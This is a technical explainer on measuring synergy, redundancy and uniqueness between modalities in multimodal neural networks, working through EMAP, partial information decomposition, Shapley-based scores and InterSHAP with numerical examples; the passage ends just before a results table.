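# Measuring Interaction Between Modalities in Neural Networks: Synergy, Redundancy and Uniqueness

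## Two meanings of interaction between modalities

A multimodal neural network takes more than one kind of input and produces a single output. Each kind of input, such as images, text, sound recordings or tables of gene-expression values, is called a modality. A familiar example pairs a photograph with a question about it, and medical models often combine a scan or microscope slide with laboratory measurements. People build these networks because some answers depend on both inputs. For example, answering "What colour is the car?" requires the picture, which shows the colour, and the question, which specifies what to report about the picture.

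It is hard to establish whether a trained network combines its inputs, partly because researchers use "interaction" to mean two different things. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (Liang, 2024) distinguishes interaction mechanics, the operation that joins the inputs, from interaction information, the kind of information involved. A network can have a lot of one and none of the other, because interaction mechanics are a property of a function and interaction information is a property of a probability distribution.

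The point at which a network combines its modalities does not determine how much they interact in its output. *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) sorts designs by where this combination, called fusion, happens. Early fusion joins the inputs before the network processes them, usually as one long vector. Intermediate fusion merges them somewhere inside the network. Late fusion runs a separate model on each modality and combines only the outputs. A linear model trained on joined text and image features fuses early, but its output is a weighted sum of the text features plus a weighted sum of the image features, with no interaction between the two. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, processes the image and caption in separate branches until the last step. That step multiplies the two branches' vectors together,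 so the effect of the image on the score depends on the caption.

A network that can combine inputs does not necessarily do so. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, recall an early visual question-answering challenge in which a method that ignored the images performed well. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *MMGist* that the problem persists. They gave five recent vision-language models the questions from 18 benchmarks without the images, and the models still averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a test of expert knowledge. The team removed 40.7% of the 23,250 questions because they were too answerable from text alone.

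Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. They had a model write new questions for 540 images, meant to require the image, and the accuracy of six open-weight models fell to between 1% and 9% without the images. Oddly, the same models also scored only 5% to 9% without images on the original questions, some of which came from AI2D. Text-only accuracy evidently depends on more than the benchmark, but it is unclear what accounts for the gap between the two studies, because they used different models and different mixes of questions.

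### Interaction in the function

An additive model is one whose output is a sum of separate functions of each modality. For text t and image v:

f(t, v) = g(t) + h(v)

Functional interaction is the part of a model's output that cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions from each modality. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for a shadow on a scan and 3 points for an abnormal blood test. A patient with both gets 5, and the model is additive. A second, non-additive model gives 5 points to patients with both signs and 0 to everyone else. Both models give the same score to a patient with both signs, but a patient with only one sign gets 2 or 3 points from the first model and 0 from the second.

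To find that out for a real network, researchers mask a modality: they replace it with an average, noise, zeros or another example's input, and run the network again. The output with only the modalities in a set A present is the coalition value v(A), a term from the theory of cooperative games. Two modalities give four coalition values, and these combine into the second difference:

Δ = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none)

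Δ is also the effect of adding the first modality when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. It is 5 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 0 for the additive risk score and 5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 5 for the other. Δ is always zero for an additive model, because every g and h term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A model is additive only if Δ is zero for every pair of inputs and every replacement, so a zero for one example and one choice of mask is not enough to prove it.

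The answer also depends on which output one measures. Suppose a classifier adds 2 units of evidence for each modality present, starting from 0, and then converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. The evidence is additive, but the probabilities are 0.50 with neither modality, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, which gives a second difference of −0.28. Hessel and Lee work with the raw scores before that conversion, while Wenderoth and colleagues work with probabilities.

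The second difference also depends on how the missing modality is masked. v(first) is meant to measure what the network computes from the first modality alone, but a network that has always received two inputs may behave strangely when one is blank. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compares LLaVA, a vision-language model, with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on text-only questions. LLaVA did consistently worse, so removing the image does not reduce it to its language model. Swapping in another example's image avoids blank inputs but creates mismatched pairs that may never occur in practice.

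### Interaction in the information

The other meaning comes from information theory, and it starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), measures in bits how uncertain its value is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average. With two modalities X₁ and X₂, I(X₁, X₂; Y) is the total information they provide together about the target Y.

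Partial information decomposition (PID), formally defined later, splits that total into four parts according to which modalities supply the information. Redundancy (R) is information that either modality supplies by itself. When someone tells an obviously funny joke while smiling, either the words or the smile alone would be enough to recognise the humour. Uniqueness (U₁ and U₂) is information that only one modality supplies, such as a medical sensor reading that no other instrument captures. Synergy (S) is information available only from the two together. Liang's example is sarcasm, which a listener recognises from the mismatch between friendly words and an unfriendly tone of voice.

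As *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) sets out for vision and language, the parts have to add up in a particular way:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

These are three equations with four unknowns, so ordinary mutual information cannot fix the four parts without some further definition. Researchers long made do with a single number instead, the three-way mutual information, which is the sum of what the modalities provide separately minus what they provide together. Substituting the equations above gives

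I(X₁; X₂; Y) = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R − S

The three-way quantity equals redundancy minus synergy, because the uniqueness terms cancel. For example, if the target is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1, each bit alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the target and the pair provides 0.81, so the three-way quantity is −0.19. A negative amount of shared information is hard to interpret. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) decompose this case into 0.31 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy, which is much easier to interpret.

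Worse, redundancy and synergy can cancel completely. Suppose the target has two parts. One is the result of a coin toss that both modalities record. The other is whether a second coin, recorded only in the first modality, matches a third coin, recorded only in the second. Each modality alone provides 1 bit about the target and the two together provide 2, so the three-way information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, although there is one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy. Now suppose the target is two unrelated coin tosses, with one recorded in each modality. All three figures are the same, so the three-way information is again 0, but all of the information is unique under the definition that Liang and colleagues adopt. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) raises the same objection to synergy minus redundancy, a measure with the opposite sign.

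On real data, synergy and redundancy usually cancel only partly. For MUStARD, a collection of videos for detecting sarcasm, Liang and colleagues estimated 0.30 bits of synergy, 0.14 of redundancy and 0.01 of uniqueness for each modality. The single number, redundancy minus synergy, would be −0.16. Its sign correctly indicates that synergy is larger, but its size is only about half the synergy, and the redundancy cannot be recovered from it.

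### Labels or predictions

R, U₁, U₂ and S measure information about a target, which in this field is either the true label or a model's prediction. If the target is the true label, they describe a dataset, and no trained model is needed. To describe a model, Liang and colleagues run it on held-out examples, replace each label with the model's prediction, and repeat the calculation.

The results for a model and its dataset need not match. The team found consistently higher values for models than for datasets. Noise is one likely reason. A label may depend on things that appear in neither modality, whereas the inputs fully determine an ordinary classifier's prediction, so the total information they carry about the prediction equals its entropy. In an extreme case, Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network on random data, where the inputs carried no information about the label. Their score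 still attributed 57.8% of the network's behaviour to interaction between the modalities, because the network had become a largely non-additive function of its inputs even though the dataset had no synergy about the label.

Using predictions as the target brings the informational measure closer to the functional one, since both then describe the model. They still measure different things, because a model can have synergy without any functional interaction. For example, a model that outputs the sum of two independent fair bits is additive, so its second difference is zero. The sum takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Each input alone provides only 0.5 bits, because the total still depends on the other input. R − S is therefore −0.5 bits. Since redundancy cannot be negative, synergy must be at least 0.5 bits, however the parts are defined.

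### Two copies of one input

The opposite case matters more in practice, because real modalities overlap a great deal. Suppose two inputs always share the same value, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the label is that value. Either input alone determines the label, so the dataset has 1 bit of redundancy and no unique information or synergy.

Three simple models solve this task perfectly: the average of the inputs, their maximum and their minimum. The second difference starts from the pair (+1, +1), and masking an input replaces it with −1, the value from another example.

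| Model | Both present | Only first | Only second | Neither | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Maximum | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Minimum | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Starting from (−1, −1) and masking with +1 gives the same second differences. Masking with the average input, 0, halves the last two differences but keeps their signs. Yet the three models make the same prediction on every example that can occur, so applying PID to the models instead of the dataset still gives 1 bit of redundancy for all three. Redundancy in the data therefore does not determine the functional interaction in the model.

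These differences have no effect on the dataset as described, because they arise only from pairs of inputs that never occur in it. But people often use two modalities because one may fail, and then such pairs can occur. Suppose a scan and a written report always agreed in training but disagree at a new hospital. The maximum gives a positive result when either is positive, and the minimum only when both are. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so which one a network learns depends on its design and on how training happened to go.

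Experiments by Wenderoth and colleagues are consistent with this. They built three kinds of artificial dataset and trained the same type of network on each. By their score, interaction accounted for 0.2% of the network's behaviour when one modality held all the information, 98.0% when the answer required both, and 38.6% when the data were redundant. They had made no prediction for the redundant case because a network could use either modality or both, which seems reasonable. The copied inputs are also evidence against reading the sign of a second difference as a type of information, with positive values as synergy and negative ones as redundancy. All three models have the same complete redundancy, but only the maximum fits that reading.

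### Scores of each modality's contribution

Two well-known scores measure how much a model relies on each modality, not how the modalities interact. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) shuffle one modality across the test examples, so that each question, for example, is paired with a random image, and measure how much accuracy the model loses. They found that newer and more accurate question-answering models tended to depend less on the image. They state that they measure each modality separately. The score also partly reflects the data, because shuffling breaks the correlation between the modalities and so gives the model a different distribution from the original one, as *SHAPE* (2022) points out.

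Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object to relying on accuracy at all. A model may use the image and still answer incorrectly, in which case deleting the image does not lower accuracy. When the task is to judge whether a caption fits a picture, a model that correctly rejects a mismatched pair will probably still reject it if the picture is blank. They instead use Shapley values. The Shapley value of a piece of input is the average change in the model's output when that piece is added, taken over all the sets of other pieces that might already be present. MM-SHAP adds up the absolute Shapley values for the words and for the image patches, then computes each modality's share of the total.

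The choice of score can change how much a model appears to rely on each modality. For LXMERT, a vision-language model, the Perceptual Scores on visual question answering were 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text, which suggests a lean towards text. MM-SHAP gave text a share of 51.5%, which is close to even.

Neither result shows whether LXMERT combines the two. With one piece of input per modality, the Shapley value of the first works out as

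φ₁ = v(first) − v(none) + ½Δ

and that of the second has the same form. Half of the second difference goes to each modality, where it is indistinguishable from what the modality contributes alone. In the copied-input example the average, the maximum and the minimum all give both inputs a Shapley value of 1, and hence a 50% share. The Perceptual Score does no better. If a coin toss settles the cases where the average is 0, shuffling either input lowers accuracy from 100% to 75% in all three models. CLIP's text share on ordinary captioned photographs was 50.3%, a figure that an additive model could match just as easily as one that multiplies its two branches together.

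## EMAP: removing interaction and measuring the loss of accuracy

To test whether a network benefits from interaction, researchers usually train one model that can combine the modalities and one that cannot, then attribute any difference in accuracy to interaction. Hessel and Lee object that these differences are often small and can come from the random seed or from how thoroughly the researchers tuned each model.

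The comparison can also mislead when one modality gets a weak encoder, the part of the network that turns raw input into features. Koloiarov, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Encoder Choice*, compared an elaborate method of combining images and tables with a simple one on seven datasets. The simple method lost on three datasets, tied on three and won on one when it used a basic table encoder, but tied on all seven when it used a much stronger one.

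Hessel and Lee's alternative, empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP), needs only one trained model. It removes the interaction from the model's outputs, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the interaction helped.

### How the projection works

Take N test examples, each a text with its image. Run the model on all N² pairings, so that every text meets every image, and put the outputs in a table with one row per text and one column per image. The EMAP prediction for text i and image j is

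f̂(tᵢ, vⱼ) = mean of row i + mean of column j − grand mean

The real examples lie on the table's diagonal. EMAP replaces the model's outputs there with these predictions and finally scores them against the true labels.

Here is a table for two examples:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Text 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Column mean | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For text 1 with image 1, EMAP predicts 2 + 2 − 1.5 = 2.5. The other three predictions are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5. These four numbers are additive, because changing text 2 to text 1 adds 1 whichever image is present. The model's outputs are 0.5 higher than the predictions for the two real pairs and 0.5 lower for the two mismatched ones.

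EMAP must subtract the grand mean because the row mean and the column mean both include the model's average output, so their sum counts it twice. Hessel and Lee subtract it in their algorithm and worked example, but one equation in the paper has a plus sign instead. This must be a misprint, since adding the grand mean would make the projection alter models that are already additive.

The difference between the model's output and its EMAP approximation is an average of second differences. For text 1 and image 1, the average covers four possible replacements, which pair either text with either image. Replacing both inputs gives a second difference of 3 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the three cases that keep at least one original input give 0, so the average is 0.5. EMAP therefore amounts to masking with every example in the test set instead of with one blank or average input.

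Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive model comes closer to the original table in total squared error. They do it by setting the derivatives of the error to zero, but there is a shorter argument. The differences left by EMAP add up to zero in every row and every column. Any other additive table differs from EMAP's by some amount aᵢ for each row plus some amount bⱼ for each column. In the squared error of that other table, the cross terms multiply each aᵢ by a row total and each bⱼ by a column total, so they all vanish:

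error of the other table = error of EMAP + Σ (aᵢ + bⱼ)²

The last term is zero only if the two tables are identical, so EMAP is the unique best fit. For a classifier with several classes, the same calculation applies to each class's score separately.

### Functional ANOVA

EMAP is a special case of an older technique from statistics, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), which splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each input and the interactions between inputs. For a text and an image:

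f(t, v) = μ + g(t) + h(v) + k(t, v)

EMAP keeps the first three terms and drops k. Hessel and Lee took the projection from work by the statistician Giles Hooker, extended it to models with several outputs, and proved that the version computed from a finite test set is optimal.

Separating main effects from interaction requires a rule, because effects can move freely between the two without changing any prediction, as Lengerich, Tan and colleagues point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. For example, tv equals (t − 1)(v − 1) + t + v − 1. The first form looks like pure interaction, while the second has a main effect for each input. Functional ANOVA fixes the split by requiring the interaction to average zero over each input, the condition that EMAP's rows and columns satisfy.

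When the inputs are independent, the variance of the output also splits into separate shares for the main effects and the interaction, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) sets out. In the two-example table, the total variance is 0.75 and the interaction accounts for 0.25, or a third. Hessel and Lee reported accuracy instead of this share because they wanted to know whether interaction improves predictions.

The shares no longer sum to the whole when the inputs are dependent, as captions and their photographs are. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, describe the terms in that case as only "hierarchically orthogonal", meaning that an interaction is uncorrelated with its own main effects, but the main effects can be correlated with each other. EMAP avoids this problem by giving all N² pairings equal weight, as if texts and images were independent.

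### Tasks that require interaction

If a task requires interaction between modalities, a method that removes interaction should ruin a model's performance. Hessel and Lee first tested this on artificial data. They drew pairs of random 100-dimensional vectors and labelled each pair by whether its dot product, a measure of how far two vectors point the same way, was positive or negative. Neither vector alone carries any information about the label. They then scrambled one vector into 2,000 numbers and the other into 1,000 to imitate two modalities.

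Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% under EMAP, and a support vector machine that could multiply features together fell from 99.6% to 49.4%. A linear model, which is additive, scored 52.8% before and after EMAP.

They also tested LXMERT on two sets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and GQA, both balanced to keep models from relying on one modality. EMAP lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer scores only 23.4% and 18.1%, so plenty of additive signal remained. Most of it probably came from the questions, because older text-only models had scored 44.3% and 41.1% on the full test sets.

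EMAP finds the additive model closest to the trained network's outputs, not the most accurate additive model. On VQA 2.0, the text-only model, which is also additive, scored higher than the projection, although on a different sample of questions.

### Seven tasks without balancing

The more surprising results came from seven datasets of social media posts that nobody had balanced, each with about 600 to 87,000 image-text pairs. Hessel and Lee trained several models that could use interaction and applied EMAP to the best one for each task. AUC in the table is the percentage chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. F1 combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases. The last column is the percentage of examples for which the model and its EMAP predicted the same label.

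| Task | Metric | Linear model | Best interactive model | Its EMAP | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: purpose of the post | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 95.6 |
| Instagram: how the meanings of image and caption relate | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 95.9 |
| Instagram: literal overlap of image and caption | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 97.4 |
| Twitter: what the image adds to the text | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 | 85.5 |
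| Reddit: which post is more popular | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 | 96.3 |
| Twitter: sentiment, smaller dataset | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 98.0 |
| Twitter: sentiment, larger dataset | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 96.7 |

Removing interaction made almost no difference on six of the seven tasks. The larger sentiment dataset best shows why comparing an interactive model with a linear one is an unreliable test for interaction. The interactive model beat the linear one by 4.8 points, but its EMAP scored only 0.2 points below it. Nearly all of the gain must therefore have come from better use of each modality separately. The sum of a nonlinear function of the image and a nonlinear function of the text is still additive, but a linear model cannot represent either function.

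The exception was the Twitter task about what an image adds to the text, where EMAP lowered the score by 2.4 points. Even there, retraining the model with a different random seed changed more labels than EMAP did. The two trained versions agreed on 75.5% of examples, while the model and its EMAP agreed on 85.5%. But retraining lowered F1 by only 0.2 points. EMAP's changes were more often for the worse, since the original model was right in 55% of the cases where exactly one of the model and its EMAP was right.

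These results come from 2020 models. LXMERT was the most capable, and the others were small classifiers that used features from fixed image and text encoders. The results are weak evidence about current vision-language models, although researchers still cite them. *Separating Module Gain From Transport Plan Contribution* (2026), a study of how models combine sound and video, is one example.

### Mismatched pairs

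With 500 test examples, 249,500 of the 250,000 pairings are mismatched. The projection therefore depends almost entirely on the model's outputs for combinations that are not in the data, such as "What colour is the car?" with a photograph of a beach.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue against this kind of procedure. Their criticism covers partial dependence functions, which hold one input fixed and average the model's output as the others vary. EMAP's row and column means are functions of this kind. In a simulation with ten features, two of them strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three others that had the same true effect. These models had learned sensible behaviour where there was data, but shuffling one of the correlated features produced combinations far from any training example. Linear models ranked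 the features correctly. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) raises the same objection to functional ANOVA when it treats dependent inputs as independent.

One remedy is to allow only plausible replacements. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for tables of numbers by changing only the part of a feature that the other features do not predict. It is much less clear how to do the same with a photograph and a sentence.

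EMAP also cannot drop the mismatched pairs altogether. If it used only the real pairs and every text occurred only once, some function of the text alone would reproduce the model's output on all of them, so every model would look additive. How much harm the mismatched pairs do depends on the task. A model such as CLIP, which learned to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, has at least seen such pairs in training, but a question-answering model may never have seen a question about a car that isn't in the image.

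### Interactions that change no decision

EMAP's other weakness is that the same interaction can cause different losses of accuracy, depending on the model's cut-off for answering "yes". In the two-example table, the real pairs have outputs of 3 and 1, and EMAP changes them to 2.5 and 0.5. If the cut-off is 2, both answers stay the same and the measured loss is zero. If it is 0.75, the second answer changes from "yes" to "no".

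This can hide the interaction in even simple logical rules. Suppose a model outputs 1 when a text feature and an image feature are both present, and 0 otherwise. EMAP gives 0.75 when both are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. A cut-off of 0.5 recovers every answer, so accuracy does not fall even though the rule is not additive. Hessel and Lee note that additive models, with a suitable cut-off, can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules for one text feature and one image feature. The exceptions are XOR ("exactly one is present"), which Wenderoth and colleagues later used in their synthetic data, and its opposite.

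The problem shrinks as rules become more complicated. With three features per modality, Hessel and Lee sampled more than 5 million random logical rules and found none that an additive model could reproduce perfectly. But a rule can still be mostly additive, and a trained network may contain a lot of interaction that only strengthens or weakens answers it would have given anyway.

Something like this happens in current models. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) swapped the images and sounds between pairs of examples and measured how far models leaned towards answering "yes". For questions about the sound, the interaction was negative in every configuration tested, as one would expect if a model's confidence levels off once both modalities point to "yes". The interaction was also smaller than the effect of either modality, so on average it changed the size of those effects but not their direction,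 and could easily go undetected in an accuracy test.

A small loss under EMAP therefore means that interaction is not helping the model get more answers right on that dataset. The model may still have a lot of interaction, since the size of the loss does not reliably measure how much there is.

### What Hessel and Lee recommend

Hessel and Lee ask researchers to report five results for a multimodal task: a constant prediction, the strongest single-modality models, the strongest additive model, the strongest interactive model, and the EMAP of that interactive model. Their emphasis on strong baselines seems right, given how much the choice of encoder affected the results of Koloiarov and colleagues.

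EMAP describes one trained model on one dataset, and they concede that it reveals no more than model comparison does about the reasoning a task requires. They offer three possible explanations for the six near-zero losses, without choosing between them. The tasks may not need interaction, the models may need far more data to learn it, or the features from each modality may be too poor to allow useful interactions. They also warn that an additive model can do well on a dataset and still fail when someone adds a few carefully chosen examples.

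The computation required also limits EMAP. It takes N² runs of the model for N examples, so Hessel and Lee applied it to random samples of 500 examples from their largest dataset. With three modalities, the number of runs grows to N³, or 125 million for 500 examples.

### Three related methods

*SHAPE* needs far fewer kinds of input, because it compares only four accuracies. It treats the modalities as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the model's accuracy. For two modalities, its cooperation score, C, is the second difference of those accuracies. Zeros replace a single missing modality, and when both are missing, the score uses the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. On tweets with images, where the text alone was enough to judge the sentiment, C was between 0 and about 1 percentage point. *SHAPE* also treats two sentences as two modalities in the task of judging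 whether one follows from the other. On that task, C reached 52 points for the best model but only 10.6 for one that joined the sentences at the last step.

Using accuracy is a problem here too, because a non-zero C does not prove functional interaction. In the copied-input example, the averaging model is right every time, whether it gets both inputs or has either one replaced by zero. Guessing is right half the time. C is then 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50 points, even though the model is perfectly additive. The team says the choice of replacement values needs more thought.

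Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, avoid replacement values by using derivatives. They measure how the effect of a small change in one input varies as the other input changes, and report an interaction if

E[(∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂)²] > 0

In an additive model, each term depends on only one input, so the mixed second derivative of the output with respect to both inputs is zero. In practice, the method computes the gradient of the output with respect to a chosen word's vector, adds up the gradient's components, and differentiates that sum with respect to every part of the image. For the word "birds", it highlighted the birds in a photograph. The method shows where an interaction occurs, which EMAP cannot do.

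They state that the test is necessary and sufficient, but that holds only for smooth functions. The maximum of two inputs is not additive, yet this derivative is zero wherever the inputs differ and does not exist where they are equal. Networks made only of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have the same problem because the functions they compute consist of flat pieces joined at creases. The problem should be less serious for transformers, which also multiply quantities together. Most of the models the team tested were transformers.

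The third method builds the separation into training. Wörtwein, Sheeber and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Additive Fusion*, introduce Multimodal Residual Optimization, which gives each modality its own network and adds further networks for combinations. If all of them train together on the total error, a combination network can learn effects that belong to a single modality. To prevent this, the team trains the single-modality networks to predict the target by themselves, and trains the combination networks only to correct the remaining errors. For two modalities the loss is

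L(y, ŷ_uni) + L(y, sg(ŷ_uni) + ŷ_bi)

where ŷ_uni is the sum of the single-modality predictions, ŷ_bi is the correction and sg ("stop-gradient") keeps the second term from altering the single-modality networks.

To check the separation, the team extended EMAP to three modalities and looked for additive effects in the combination networks. On simple artificial data they found almost none, whereas ordinary joint training left many. Across ten prediction tasks, mostly about emotion and sentiment, the full models averaged 0.599, compared with 0.587 without the combination networks. The gap is small, much as Hessel and Lee found, but its exact size means little because the averages mix correlations, accuracies and AUCs.

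Human judgments of emotion were also largely additive. People rated clips from the transcript, the silent video or muffled audio alone, and then from the full recording. A weighted sum of the three separate ratings explained 85% of the variation in the full ratings. The models tended to use slightly more interaction on clips where that sum failed to predict how pleasant the emotion was (a correlation of 0.20), but there was no significant correlation for how intense it was.

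## InterSHAP: the share of a model's output due to interaction

InterSHAP, which Wenderoth and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures the percentage of a model's output that is due to interaction between modalities. EMAP, by contrast, detects interaction only if removing it changes the model's answers. Because InterSHAP measures the output directly, it needs no correct labels and also applies to inaccurate models. An additive model scores 0%, and a two-modality model scores 100% if neither modality has any effect without the other.

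### The Shapley value

InterSHAP builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among the players who produced it. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". When researchers apply it to a model, the players are the inputs. Imagine that the inputs arrive one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when it arrives:

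φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give an example with two symptoms. A model predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average risk is 20. Knowing only that a patient has one of the symptoms raises the expected risk to 40. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 20 points, and the second adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom a Shapley value of 30, and together they account for the rise from 20 to 80. When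 the team asked 34 people to divide those 60 points between the symptoms, the most common answer was an equal split.

The main argument for Shapley values, as *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) explains, is that no other method of this type has all three of these desirable properties. The values add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline. An input that never changes the output gets a value of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every coalition as before, that input's value does not fall. However, each Shapley value mixes an input's own effect with its share of the interaction.

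### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index separates the two by averaging second differences instead of single changes. For a pair of inputs i and j, the average runs over the sets of other inputs that might already be there. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived the index from axioms similar to those behind the Shapley value. Lundberg and colleagues halve it, so that each member of the pair gets an equal share:

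φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!) ] × Δᵢⱼ(S)

Δᵢⱼ(S) is the second difference for i and j when the inputs in S are already present. Whatever remains of an input's Shapley value after subtracting its shares of the interactions is its main effect:

φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − Σ φᵢⱼ

With only two inputs, there are no other inputs to average over, so φ₁₂ and φ₂₁ are each half of the ordinary second difference. For the fever and the cough, Δ is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Each symptom has 10 points of interaction and a main effect of 20.

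### From the index to a percentage

Wenderoth and colleagues treat each modality as a single player, so a table of 4,000 gene measurements counts once. They arrange the results in a grid with the main effects on the diagonal and the halved interactions everywhere else. InterSHAP is the sum of the absolute interactions divided by the sum of all the absolute entries:

InterSHAP = Σ |φᵢⱼ| for i ≠ j, divided by Σ |φᵢⱼ| for all i and j

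For two modalities, the two halves add up to the whole second difference, and each main effect is simply what the modality does by itself:

InterSHAP = |Δ| / ( |v(first) − v(none)| + |v(second) − v(none)| + |Δ| )

The fever model's InterSHAP score is 20 / (20 + 20 + 20), or 33%. It is easy to leave out one of the two halves of the interaction by mistake. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) counts only one half in a worked example and gets 2.4%, whereas Wenderoth and colleagues' formula gives 4.8%.

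Because InterSHAP is a ratio, it can change while the interaction stays the same. Lundberg and colleagues describe a second version of the fever model that adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. The second difference is still 20, but the main effect of the cough rises from 20 to 25, so InterSHAP falls from 33% to 31%.

The percentage also depends on how inputs are masked. The fever model replaces an unknown symptom with the average over patients. If it instead treated an unknown symptom as absent, the four coalition values would be 80, 0, 0 and 0, and the same model would score 100%. Both scores are valid, but scores from different kinds of masking are not comparable. Wenderoth and colleagues mask a modality by replacing it with the same modality from another training example. They repeat this several times and average the outputs.

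### One score for a dataset or one for each example

Global InterSHAP averages each main effect and interaction over the dataset, takes the absolute values of those averages, and then computes the ratio. Local InterSHAP computes a ratio for each example, and Wenderoth and colleagues average these ratios to get a single figure for a dataset.

They prefer the global version for describing a whole dataset because opposing effects cancel, which keeps the score from inflating. Random errors from masking cancel too. In the local version, every error makes some absolute value larger, so even a model with no interaction scores slightly above zero.

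However, genuine interactions can also cancel. In the table's example, a model predicts the class from the maximum of the two copied inputs from earlier, which are always both +1 or both −1. The output is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts for the original example, the same output Wenderoth and colleagues use. Masking replaces values with those from a random example.

| Example | Both present | One present | Neither | Each main effect | Second difference | InterSHAP |
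|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 33% |
| Both inputs −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 100% |
| Average | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

The global score is 0%, the same as for an additive model that averages the two inputs, so a global score of zero does not prove that a model is additive. The local score is the mean of 33% and 100%, or 67%.

Using an output that follows the predicted class also matters. If global InterSHAP for the fever model were computed from the raw risk across all four types of patient, the average risk would be 20 whether the model was given both symptoms, one or neither. Every main effect and interaction would then average zero, and the score would be 0 divided by 0. The same problem can arise when the global version is applied to a model that predicts a number instead of a class, at least when the masks come from the same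 data.

### Tests on artificial data

To check the score, Wenderoth and colleagues built datasets with known structure, called HD-XOR (high-dimensional XOR). Each example starts with two random bits, and the label depends on whether exactly one is 1. Each bit then becomes a long list of random numbers that average 0.35 if the bit is 1 and −0.35 if it is 0.

The datasets differ in where these lists go. In the synergy data, each modality contains one list. In the uniqueness data, one modality contains both lists and the other modality contains only noise. In the redundancy data, both modalities contain both lists. A fourth dataset has random inputs and random labels. The team then multiplied each modality by a different random matrix, so that the same information would look different in each.

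Each dataset has 20,000 examples, with 110 numbers in one modality and 90 in the other. The team trained a small, fully connected network on the joined inputs with three random seeds. For the uniqueness and synergy data, they also tested the exact XOR rule to separate errors in the scores from errors in the network. The uniqueness data is a good control because the network still has to learn XOR, but within one modality. A score that was high for any complicated function would be high on both datasets.

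The table shows InterSHAP as a percentage. The PID row shows the estimated synergy, the EMAP row shows how many F1 points the model loses under EMAP, and the SHAPE row shows the SHAPE cooperation score, also in F1 points.

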